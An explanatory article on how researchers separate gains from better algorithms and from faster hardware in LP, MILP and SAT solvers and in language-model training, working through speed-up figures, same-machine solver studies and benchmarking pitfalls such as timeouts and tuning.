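# Measuring algorithmic progress in optimisation and machine learning, and forecasting from it

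## What is being measured: better methods versus faster machines

Algorithmic progress means achieving more with a given amount of computation by using better methods. Computers solve most problems far faster than they did in 1990, partly because chips improved and partly because people found methods that need less computation. Researchers in two fields have worked hardest to separate these causes. In operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, they can run optimisation software from 1988 and compare it with its successors. In machine learning, where programs learn from data, they usually measure how much computation it takes to reach a fixed result.

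The most frequently quoted figure concerns a single production-planning problem, which supposedly became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. It reached a wide audience through *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report to the US president from a council of scientific advisers. The council credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. By his account, the problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took roughly one minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms. Newspapers repeated the claim. A March 2011 blog post, the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law*, relays a remark by the computer scientist Edward Lazowska that algorithms make the gains of Moore's law (the regular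 doubling of transistor density on chips) "look trivial".

### The problems and the programs

The production-planning problem was a linear program (LP), which means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. *Optimization and OR* (Grötschel, 2024) gives a small example, in which the aim is to find the cheapest diet of x units of potatoes and y units of beans. Each unit costs 1, and the diet must contain enough protein (2x + y ≥ 3) and enough carbohydrate (x + 2y ≥ 3). Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 6, so the total cost x + y is at least 2, and one unit of each food costs exactly 2. The production-planning problem has the same form, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

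A solver is a program that solves a class of such problems, and an instance is one specific problem given to it. Most LP solvers offer the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow, and barrier methods, which move through its interior. Primal simplex works on the problem as stated, while dual simplex works on a mirror-image problem with the same optimal value.

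In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some variables must be whole numbers. If both requirements in the diet rise to 4 and the shop sells only whole sacks, the diet problem becomes a MILP. Without the whole-sack rule, the best diet is 4/3 of a sack of each food, at a cost of 8/3. Rounding down leaves the shopper short of both nutrients, and rounding up costs 4. The best whole-sack diet is two sacks of one food and one of the other, at a cost of 3. Solvers find it by branch-and-bound. They first solve the LP without the whole-number rule, which gives x = 4/3, then split the problem into the cases x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 and solve an LP for each. Here both cases give whole numbers at a cost of 3, so the search stops after three LPs. With thousands of whole-number variables, the tree of cases can grow too large for any machine to search. This is why MILPs are much harder than LPs, and why a method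 that prunes the tree can help more than a faster chip.

In machine learning the product is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of error. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the loss to 0.69.

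Compute is the amount of computation used, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates the compute C needed to train a network with N parameters on D tokens as C ≈ 6ND. Training a network with one million parameters on one billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The paper counts one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. A new design that reached the same loss with 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP would be twice as good, whatever machine it ran on.

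### Where the 43 million comes from

Grötschel's solver figures trace back to Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX in 1988 and later co-founded its rival Gurobi. *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), credits him for the numbers on LP progress. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives the timings for the planning problem. In November 2002, Bixby started running CPLEX 1.0, the 1988 release, on a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same processor, the 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 release.

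So nobody timed the 82 years, which is roughly 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 (81.6 years). The headline speedup of 43 million, about the number of minutes in 82 years, is almost certainly one measured factor times a round estimate of how much machines had improved. Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, quotes Bixby's machine factor for 1988 to 2000 as 800, which would make the total 35 million. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, gives 1,600 for 1988 to 2004, which would make it 70 million. A workstation of 1988 would probably not have had enough memory for the problem. According to Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, the largest LP that a PC with 512 MB could handle in 1999 had about 1.7 million variables, hardly more than this one.

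The 43,500 figure is sound, though, because Bixby kept the instance, the processor and the required answer the same and changed only the code. But it is the gain on one instance, and there is no reason to expect a similar gain on the next. His average algorithmic gain for LPs between 1988 and 2004 was 3,300, about a thirteenth as much. The gain also depends on the starting year. Bixby (2009) gives timings for another planning LP, which took more than 40 hours with the 1988 code, 18 minutes with the 1994 code and 12 minutes with the 2004 code, so the gain over the last decade was only 1.5. Koch and colleagues list nine MILP instances on which they compared old code on an old PC with new code on a new one. The speed-ups range from 33 to 43,725, and the examples that become famous tend to come from the top of such a range.

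### Multiplying and converting speed-ups

A speed-up is the old running time, or the old amount of computation, divided by the new one for the same result. Write t(program, machine) for a running time. Then

t(old, old) / t(new, new) = [t(old, old) / t(old, new)] × [t(old, new) / t(new, new)]

or in words: total speed-up = hardware factor × algorithmic factor. The hardware factor compares two machines running the old program, and the algorithmic factor compares two programs on the new machine. When all the times come from one experiment the equation is plain arithmetic, because the middle term cancels. People seldom have all of them. They take a hardware factor from one place and an algorithmic factor from another, and the product is then exact only if code and machine do not interact, so that old and new programs gain equally from the new machine. Programs written for many-core processors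 or graphics chips, such as the LP solver *cuPDLPx* (2025), break that condition.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a paper on statistical estimation, multiplies an estimated 780,000-fold speed-up in MILP software between 1991 and 2015 by an estimated 570,000-fold speed-up in hardware between 1993 and 2015, giving "around 450 billion", a speed-up nobody has observed on an instance. The two periods do not match, and the hardware factor looks far too high for solvers, because Koch and colleagues found that unchanged solver code ran only about 20 times faster on a recent PC than on one from around 2001.

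A reported speed-up may include gains from faster machines as well as better methods. For example, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up of MILP solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, which includes both.

Speed-ups over different periods need a common unit. Suppose a speed-up S accumulates over T years at a steady rate r, so that S = e^(rT). Taking logarithms gives the annual rate in log points:

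r = ln(S) / T

The yearly factor is e^r, which equals S^(1/T). The doubling time d satisfies e^(rd) = 2, so

d = ln(2) / r = T · ln(2) / ln(S)

A rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

In a made-up example, a 2010 program takes 2,560 seconds on a 2010 computer and 320 seconds on a 2020 computer, and a 2020 program takes 10 seconds on the 2020 computer. The hardware factor is 8 (2,560/320), the algorithmic factor is 32 (320/10) and the total is 256. The table gives the conversions, followed by Bixby's LP figures.

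| Case | Speed-up | Years | Annual rate (log points) | Yearly factor | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up case, machines | 8 | 10 | 0.208 | 1.23 | 3.33 |
| Made-up case, methods | 32 | 10 | 0.347 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Made-up case, both | 256 | 10 | 0.555 | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| Production-planning LP, methods, 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 15 | 0.712 | 2.04 | 0.97 |
| Average LP, methods, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 16 | 0.506 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
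| Average LP, machines, 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 16 | 0.461 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| The other planning LP, methods, 1994–2004 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 17.1 |

The practical reason for working in log points is that annual rates then add, whereas doubling times do not. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so rates of 0.208 and 0.347 combine to 0.555. Logarithms also change how lopsided a split looks. In the 43-million example, the algorithmic factor is 43 times the hardware factor, but algorithms contribute about 15 doublings and hardware about 10.

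### Why anyone wants the number

The council used its example to argue that the government should fund basic work on algorithms and software as well as hardware, because chips were approaching physical limits. Ho and colleagues instead ask how much of the recent improvement in language models came from better training methods and how much from bigger models and more data. They estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, but still find that growth in compute contributed more. This matters for planning, since a field that improves mainly by spending more will slow down when its budget grows more slowly.

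Forecasting from past algorithmic progress is easy to get wrong. Bixby's slides *Linear Programming* (2022) report no significant algorithmic improvement for LPs between 2004 and about 2015, followed by a roughly threefold gain on large models. Extending the earlier average rate of 0.506 per year (in natural-log units) from 2004 to 2015 would have predicted a further 260-fold gain.

### Choices behind every measurement

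Measuring progress requires deciding what counts as the same result. For an LP this is easy, because the optimal value is the same whichever program finds it. For a MILP, researchers can require a proven optimum or accept a solution within a small gap. Neural network training has no natural end point, so researchers choose one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Comparison is harder when the old method never reaches the chosen result. Koch and colleagues describe an LP with 29 million variables that no code could solve when it became public in 2008. It was first solved in 2009, in a run that took 139 days, and they describe progress in that first year as infinite.

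When a solver cannot finish an instance, researchers usually set a time limit and score the instance as if it had finished at the limit. If the new code needs 10 seconds and the old one never finishes, a limit of 10,000 seconds gives a speed-up of 1,000, and a limit of 100,000 seconds gives 10,000. Hernandez and Brown note that such limits make older solvers look faster than they are, so the estimated speed-up is conservative. Koch and colleagues are more critical, concluding that one can reach any speed-up by adding instances the old code cannot solve and raising the time limit.

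Researchers can measure the resources a method uses in seconds, operations, samples or money. Seconds measure how long a user waits, but they vary from run to run. Koch and colleagues saw differences of 25% and more on one computer, because modern processors change their clock speed with the load. Counting operations removes the effect of the machine's speed but ignores the time the processor spends waiting for memory. When data are scarce, counting samples is better. Ho and colleagues cite work by Dorner on programs that learn by trial and error in games and simulated physics, where the number of tries needed for a fixed score halved every 5 to 18 months. Buyers care about price, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper, so isolating the gains from better methods requires dividing out that effect.

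The choice of test problems can also raise the measured speed-up. Instances are seldom added to public collections because they were easy, and Koch and colleagues point out that discarding the easy ones raises the measured speed-up further. The ordinary average can also mislead. If a new solver is twice as fast on one instance and half as fast on another, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like progress. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, so solver studies generally use it instead.

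Finally, one can follow a single method through time or take the best available at each date. Bixby's figure of 3,300 compares the primal simplex code of 1988 with whichever of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier was later fastest on each instance, and he concedes that one can argue about whether this is legitimate. Koch and colleagues go further and use a virtual best solver, an imaginary program that always picks the fastest available solver for each instance. No user has such a program, and in an earlier comparison the fastest and slowest of three commercial solvers differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on single instances. But following one method can miss the progress entirely. Koch and colleagues write that in LP solving a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster, even though the best available choice did.

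## Timing old and new optimisation solvers on the same machine

The most direct way to separate better methods from faster machines is to keep the machine fixed. Researchers run an old and a current release of a solver on the same modern computer and the same instances, then average the speed-ups to get the algorithmic factor for the years between the two releases. Bixby's comparison of 29.8 days with 59.1 seconds used this design on a single instance. Other studies used hundreds, yet the results of two of them differ by a factor of more than 400 for the same pair of programs, mostly because they treat unfinished runs differently.

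### Getting old programs to run

Companies sell the best solvers as compiled programs under licences that expire, so old releases are hard to obtain. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, list four ways to compare an old method with a new one: copy the published times, run the old code on an old machine, recompile it for a new machine, or reimplement the method from its description. Published times come from other machines and usually cover too few instances, since detecting a small change takes several hundred. Reimplementing a method takes a long time and earns no scientific credit, and if the new version performs badly, nobody can tell whether the method or the new code is at fault.

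They then tried to reproduce a table of 59 results from 1998 for SIP, an academic MILP solver. Their institute in Berlin still had a Sun workstation of the original type, but it had no compiler. SIP also needed CPLEX 5.0 to solve its LPs. Any licence for that release had long expired, and IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, would not release the old code. Tobias Achterberg, who worked at IBM, eventually recompiled everything for a modern Intel machine. The number of branch-and-bound nodes (cases the search examines) matched the old table for all but three instances. One of those runs crashed, and the other two probably diverged because the Intel processor keeps 80 bits in intermediate results, whereas the Sun kept 64.

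Koch and colleagues had similar trouble comparing solvers from 2001 and 2020, and say twenty years is about the longest span such a comparison can cover. Some 32-bit programs from 2001 failed to start on one of their newer systems, and the vendors had to supply the old releases.

### How newer solvers avoid work

Most of the progress in MILP comes from examining fewer nodes. Commercial solvers used fairly plain branch-and-bound until the late 1990s, although mathematicians had been publishing better ideas for thirty years. In 1998, CPLEX 6.5 added as many of these ideas as its developers could fit in, and Bixby measured a more than tenfold gain from that one release.

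Presolve rewrites the problem before the search starts. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 whole-number variables, on which branch-and-bound had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. The same difficulty arises when a solver maximises x + y, where x and y are whole numbers of either sign and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Without the whole-number rule, the best value is 1/2. When the solver restricts one variable, the other can compensate and keep the sum at 1/2 in at least one branch, so the search never ends. Presolve can avoid this search by dividing the constraint by 2 to get x + y ≤ 1/2. Since a sum of whole numbers is whole, x + y ≤ 0, and the optimum is 0.

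Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional points without removing any whole-number solution. In the whole-sack diet problem, the best diet without the whole-number rule takes 8/3 sacks in total, so any whole-sack diet needs at least 3. With x + y ≥ 3 added, the best corners of the LP are the whole-number points (1, 2) and (2, 1). The solver then finishes after two LPs without branching.

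Heuristics search for a decent solution early. Buying two sacks of each food costs 4, for example, and once a solver has found this solution it can drop every branch whose LP has a minimum cost of 4 or more.

The three techniques can greatly shorten a search. Bixby shows a supply-chain scheduling model on which CPLEX 5.0 (1997) examined 489,870 nodes and took almost an hour. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) added 215 cutting planes, examined 12 nodes and finished in 0.63 seconds with the same optimal value. The techniques also make one another more effective, since a presolve step that removes some variables often lets another remove more. This makes it hard to say how much each contributed, even by switching them off one at a time.

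LP solvers have no branch-and-bound tree to prune. Their gains since 2001 came from better presolve, better handling of matrices that are mostly zeros, and barrier methods that use several processor cores. Koch and colleagues see little theoretical progress behind these gains.

### The CPLEX studies

Nearly all the early same-machine studies timed CPLEX, and several of their authors had helped to write it. For LPs, Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, credited algorithms and machines with a speed-up of about a thousandfold each, so a model that might have taken a year to solve a decade earlier took under 30 seconds. The gains were slowing by then. Between 1997 and 2001 the geometric mean speed-up over 677 LPs was 2.3, although models with more than 500,000 constraints were solved over 20 times faster.

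Koch and colleagues also summarise the MILP studies. Bixby and colleagues (2004) ran CPLEX 5.0 from 1997 and CPLEX 8.0 from 2002 on 758 instances and found a geometric mean speed-up of about 12. On instances that took the older release more than 27 hours, the mean speed-up was 528. Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) compared CPLEX 8.0 with CPLEX 12.5 from 2012. The mean speed-up was 4.71 on 2,928 instances and 78.6 on those that were hard for version 8.0. Both of these 2013 figures are too low, because version 8.0 hit the time limit of 10,000 seconds on 732 instances and version 12.5 on only 87.

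The longest comparison, from CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to CPLEX 11.0 (2007), has two published results. Lodi (2010) reports a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 over 1,734 MILPs, while Bixby gives a speedup of more than 29,000. The two results appear to come from the same experiment, since Lodi and Bixby's later slides both report 1,852 models and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run.

Lodi compared the first and last versions directly. Bixby ran all twelve versions, compared each with the next, and multiplied the eleven results. For each pair he used only the models that at least one of the two versions could solve. The two methods can give different speedups, as in a made-up example with three versions, two models and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Model A takes 100, 10 and 1 seconds. Model B hits the limit with the first two versions and takes 10 seconds with the last. Compared directly, the last version is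 100 times faster than the first on A and at least 100 times faster on B, so the measured mean speedup is 100. In the chained comparison, the first step counts only A, because neither version solves B, and gives 10. The second step gives 10 for A and 100 for B, with a geometric mean of about 32. Multiplying the two steps gives a speedup of about 316.

If every step had averaged over both models, the product would have been 100. So Bixby is assuming that the gains of the early versions would have carried over to models that those versions could not yet solve. He calls his figure a projection, which seems right. Lodi's figure is a lower bound, because each unfinished run counts as if it had ended at 30,000 seconds, and CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15.0% of the models, compared with 67.1% for version 11.0.

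The chained factor of 29,000 in 16 years means doubling every 13 months, while the direct factor of 67.9 means doubling every 32. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives a doubling time of 13 months for 1,892 MILPs over 21 years, which matches the chained series when it is extended to 2012 with Bixby's factor of 16.2 for Gurobi. The well-known 55,000-fold algorithmic speed-up that Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010) take from CPLEX's internal tests in *MIPLIB 2010* is also much closer to the chained result than to the direct one.

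### 2001 against 2020

Koch and colleagues combined solvers from several vendors into an old and a new virtual best solver. The old one takes the fastest result from CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new one takes the fastest from CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020) and Xpress 8.11 (2020), with MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 added for LPs. All solvers ran with default settings on one PC with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 64 GB of memory. The old solvers used a single thread, meaning one processor core, except in barrier methods. The new solvers ran once with a single thread and once with up to eight, and the faster time counted.

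The LP set had 60 instances, including three large energy-system models added because no benchmark had ever contained them. Most of the others came from public benchmarks. The 339 MILPs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public library of MILPs from research and industry, started in 1992. Koch and colleagues left out twelve MILPs that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, and some that both generations solved too quickly to time.

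For the average they used a shifted geometric mean. The mathematician Hans Mittelmann, who has published solver timings since the 1990s, explains it in Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), a set of slides that he updated in March 2026. For N instances with times c₁ to c_N and a shift s,

mean = [(c₁ + s) × (c₂ + s) × … × (c_N + s)]^(1/N) − s

Mittelmann typically uses a shift of 10 seconds, while Koch and colleagues use one second. The shift keeps tiny instances from dominating the mean. Suppose a new solver cuts one instance from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds and leaves another at 1,000 seconds. The plain geometric mean gives a speed-up of 3.2, though no user would notice the difference. With a shift of 10 seconds, the mean falls only from 91.0 to 90.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.005.

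Both generations of solvers finished 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MILPs within 24 hours. On those instances, the algorithmic factor was about 9 for LPs and about 50 for MILPs. The old solvers were never faster than the new ones and tied on one instance. The slowest instance that the old solvers finished within a day took the new ones less than three minutes.

To add the effect of hardware, Koch and colleagues timed CPLEX's network simplex code, a specialised method for flows through networks, on old and new machines. They used it because it took exactly the same number of steps in versions 7.0 and 12.10. Their slides show that the mean time over 16 instances fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 55.6 seconds on the i7, a factor of 20.6. A second test, with the CPLEX 7 barrier method on 33 LPs, gave an average factor of 21, with single instances ranging from 16 to 47.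 Multiplying the software speed-ups by 20 gives total speed-ups of about 180 for LPs and 1,000 for MILPs. But the hardware factor applies to an otherwise idle processor. With all the i7's cores busy, the network simplex code took 121 seconds, which halved the factor.

The network test also checked the effect of compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions and have improved since 2001. Version 12.10 took 55.8 seconds on the new PC, practically the same as version 7.0, so newer compilers cannot account for much of the 9-fold and 50-fold speedups.

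Two other things might inflate the measured speedup. The new ensemble is larger, with three MILP solvers instead of two and five LP solvers instead of three, and picking the fastest of more programs gives a better time even if no program has improved. The new solvers could also use eight threads. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch put the average speedup from multithreading at roughly a factor of 3 in 2012, so part of the factor of 50 probably comes from extra hardware that the old MILP codes could not use. Koch and colleagues count this gain as algorithmic because using several cores takes new algorithms, but they do not report how large the factor would be with one thread.

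The table puts the same-machine studies side by side.

| Study | Releases | Instances | Average speed-up | Years | Annual rate (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, LPs | CPLEX, 1997–2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.208 |
| Bixby and co-authors, MILPs | CPLEX, 1997–2002 | 758 | 12 | 5 | 0.497 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling, MILPs | CPLEX, 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | 10 | 0.155 |
| Lodi, MILPs, direct | CPLEX, 1991–2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 16 | 0.264 |
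| Bixby, MILPs, chained | CPLEX, 1991–2007 | 1,892 | 29,000 | 16 | 0.642 |
| Koch and colleagues, LPs | Virtual best, 2001–2020 | 56 | 9 | 20 | 0.110 |
| Koch and colleagues, MILPs | Virtual best, 2001–2020 | 105 | 50 | 20 | 0.196 |

The high rate for 1997–2002 includes the 1998 release, which drew on a backlog of theory that vendors could use up only once. The other MILP rates do not form a clean trend either, because each study used its own instances and handled timeouts in its own way.

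### Instances the old solvers never finish

The factor of 50 leaves out 234 of the 339 MILPs, which the old solvers failed to finish in a day. Averaging only over instances that both programs solve favours the weaker one. For problems with nothing to optimise, Koch, Martin and Pfetsch imagine a useless solver that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is a valid answer. No other solver can beat it on the few instances it solves.

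The usual alternative is to score an unfinished run at the time limit. A harsher version, the penalised average runtime or PAR score, counts it as a multiple of the limit, so that PAR10 means ten times the limit. Koch and colleagues applied both to the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017 to show what happens to the "speed-up":

| Time limit | Unfinished run counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
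|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Every cell compares the same programs. If the old solvers time out on a share f of the instances and the new ones finish them all, making the penalty ten times heavier multiplies a geometric mean by about 10^f. In the 24-hour row, each step to the right multiplies the result by 4.9, which corresponds to f = 0.69. The timeouts, and the penalty the analyst chooses for them, determine the size of these numbers. The figure of 37 is close to 50 more or less by chance, because the new solvers took 104 seconds on average on the instances the old ones failed to solve, and 3,600 seconds divided by 104 is 35.

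Koch and colleagues therefore report two results separately: the factor of 50 on instances that both old and new solvers solved, and the 149 of the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017 (62%) that no old solver could finish within a day on the modern PC. (They print 156 in one place, but only 149 agrees with the percentage.) All three new solvers finished 105 of the 149 within six hours, and only twelve instances were solved by only one of them. The fastest new solver took less than ten minutes on 123 of the 149.

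A longer time limit would not have helped the old solvers much, since only 14 instances took them between two and 24 hours. For most MILPs, a given solver either finishes quickly or does not finish in any practical time, and a faster computer mainly speeds up the instances the solver could already solve. Koch and colleagues conclude that making an intractable instance solvable almost always takes a better algorithm.

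The 62% needs care too, because of how instances were selected. According to the slides, an instance could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set only if at least one solver of that time solved it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The solvers of 2020 were therefore almost certain to succeed, while the solvers of 2001 had no similar advantage. The figure is the share of problems solvable now that were out of reach in 2001. It leaves out problems that neither generation can solve, some of which are old. Five instances from MIPLIB 2003 were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite a lot of effort.

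### Tuning, default settings and luck

Instance libraries are biased in several directions. Users write models that current solvers can handle, so libraries contain few formulations that nobody could solve, which hides some of the progress. *MIPLIB 2010* notes that vendors tend to tune their solvers to models that are already solvable, and it therefore includes a separate set of 164 very hard instances.

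Koch and colleagues concede that vendors tuned heavily on the 2010 and 2017 libraries and that this probably inflates their result. They found no clear difference between the speed-ups on the 2010 and the 2017 instances, but since vendors had tuned on both, this comparison reveals little about the effect of tuning. Mittelmann has a better test, an LP benchmark with 49 public instances and 16 hidden ones. He scores each solver by dividing its mean time by that of the fastest solver, and compares the scores with and without the hidden instances. Adding them worsened MOSEK's score from 5.95 to 7.49 and that of Huawei's OptVerse from 1.45 to 1.76, but improved the score of the academic solver SoPlex from 116 to 94. Tuning on the public instances could explain why MOSEK and OptVerse did worse, but so could hidden instances that happen to suit COPT, the fastest solver in that test.

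Another objection is that vendors may choose default settings better now than they did in 2001, in which case an expert tuning by hand could have gained more from the old programs than from the new ones. Koch and colleagues answer that new solvers also have more settings to adjust, and that tuning every instance by hand was beyond their study. In the slides they add that a fair contest would need vendors to submit their own settings, as they do for the SPEC benchmarks of computer hardware. Tuning can have a large effect. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), a report on an add-on that chooses settings automatically, reports that CPLEX 12.9 with the add-on solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances, more than any solver it was compared with. This is a vendor's result on public instances, so the add-on may be tuned to them.

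Running times also depend partly on luck. Listing the constraints of a MILP in a different order leaves the problem mathematically the same, but it can greatly change the running time because the solver breaks ties differently and the search takes another path. This is called performance variability. To see whether it had changed between the old and new solvers, Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each commonly solved instance ten times and ran every version with a two-hour limit. They scored how much the number of nodes varied, with zero meaning that shuffling made no difference. The average score was 0.138 for the old solvers, 0.070 for the new ones with a single thread and 0.114 with eight.

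Variability matters little for a 50-fold average over 105 instances, but a lot for results on instances chosen because the old solver was slow. For example, two equally good solvers might each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on any instance, with equal probability. On the instances where the first took 1,000 seconds, the second would take 10 seconds on about half and 1,000 on the rest, so its geometric mean speed-up would be about 10 even though it is no better. Some of the 528-fold gain on instances that took CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours will come from this selection effect, though surely not most of it.

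### The record since 2020

Most of the companies have left Mittelmann's tables, which would otherwise be the natural place to look for later progress. At the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, the American operations research society, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. It presented these as Mittelmann's results, but they covered only 99 of the 240 instances of MIPLIB 2017, and only the full set is a benchmark. Gurobi apologised at the conference, but IBM and FICO, the owners of CPLEX and Xpress, still had their numbers removed, and Mittelmann removed Gurobi's as well. Gurobi later returned, but left again in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Alibaba's MindOpt left that December. None of the three MILP solvers in the 2020 virtual best remains in the public tables.

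Chinese companies filled much of the gap. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists COPT from Cardinal Operations (2019), MindOpt (2020), OptVerse (2021) and TAYLOR (2024) from Huawei, and LeOPT from Lenovo (2022), and notes that some of them have ranked near the top of Mittelmann's benchmarks. COPT now leads most of those benchmarks. The site *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* computes a virtual best solver from his published times. On the MIPLIB 2017 run of November 2025, the virtual best needed 0.85 times COPT's time and solved 93% of the instances, against COPT's 91%. On an LP benchmark from January 2026, which includes solvers that run on graphics chips, the virtual best needed only 0.31 times the leading program's time. Choosing well among the listed solvers therefore still saves a lot of time on LPs, but little on MILPs, where the main rivals are missing.

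The tables also do not form a time series. In the results from the 2023 INFORMS meeting, Gurobi solved 227 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances within two hours each, COPT 212, and the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP 159 and 137. In the latest run COPT solved 219, HiGHS 162 and SCIP 136. Mittelmann changed the computer and shuffled the rows and columns between the two runs, so the similar counts for HiGHS and SCIP do not show that these solvers stopped improving.

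In Mittelmann's results for the 2025 meeting, OptVerse was slightly ahead of COPT on the shuffled instances, with a mean of 117 seconds against 133. Mittelmann noted that he received OptVerse more than three weeks after COPT. After the meeting he shuffled the instances again with a new random seed, and COPT's mean fell to 101 seconds while OptVerse's rose to 173. Either program may also have changed between the runs, but an order that reverses like this is poor evidence that either solver is faster.

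Solvers are now also tested on how quickly they find good solutions, whether or not they prove them optimal. *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026), from the modelling software company GAMS, presents one such test. It uses the primal integral, which adds up over time the gap between a solver's best solution so far and the best known one, so a solver that finds a good solution early has a smaller integral. Mittelmann's slides give only an average for the commercial solvers on this test, without naming them. On average, they proved optimality on 180 of 233 instances, against 97 for HiGHS, and their primal integral was less than a quarter as large.

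Nobody appears to have repeated the 2001–2020 comparison for a later pair of years. In July 2026 *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still cited Koch and colleagues for solver speed-ups, alongside a 2025 article by Clautiaux and Ljubić. Vendors publish figures for their own products, and FICO advertises that Xpress solves MILPs up to 5.7 times faster than in 2020. That is a best case, so it should not be multiplied by the average 50-fold speed-up for the previous two decades.

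## Testing old and new code on old and new machines

A same-machine study compares an old and a new program on today's computer. The new program's advantage may be much smaller on the computer the old one was written for, in which case part of the gain comes from the combination of new code and new hardware. Checking for this takes four runs, with each program running on both an old and a new machine.

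### Reading the four times

The made-up example in the first section didn't include the running time of the 2020 program on the 2010 computer. Suppose someone finds a working 2010 computer and the program takes 400 seconds to run on it.

| | 2010 computer | 2020 computer | Hardware effect (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 program | 2,560 s | 320 s | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| 2020 program | 400 s | 10 s | ln 40 = 3.69 |
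| Algorithm effect (log points) | ln 6.4 = 1.86 | ln 32 = 3.47 | total: ln 256 = 5.55 |

There are now two algorithm effects, one for each computer. The interaction is the difference between them, 3.47 − 1.86 = 1.61, and the two hardware effects differ by the same amount. With t(program, machine) as before,

interaction = ln [ t(old, new) × t(new, old) / ( t(old, old) × t(new, new) ) ]

and the total is the algorithm effect on the old machine, plus the hardware effect for the old program, plus the interaction: 1.86 + 2.08 + 1.61 = 5.55.

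If the 2020 program had taken 80 seconds on the old computer, the interaction would be zero and the split would be the same on either computer. Because it took 400 seconds, better methods account for 33% of the total when measured on the old computer and 63% when measured on the new one. Same-machine studies report the higher figure. Koch and colleagues multiplied an algorithm factor from a new PC by a hardware factor for old code, which gives the right total (if the instances are comparable) but credits the whole interaction to the algorithms. Splitting the interaction equally is only a convention, and here it gives 2.66 for methods and 2.88 for hardware, in natural logs.

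### Twenty years of SAT solvers

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)" is true when b and c are both true. In the early 1990s the main complete solvers backtracked. They set a variable, followed the consequences and undid the choice when they hit a contradiction. Later solvers also learn from contradictions. If a solver finds that a and b cannot both be true, it adds "not a or not b" to the formula and never tries that combination again.

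Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 computer with Intel Xeon processors. Every run had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory, and the test set had 200 instances. The numbers of solved instances were:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
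|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
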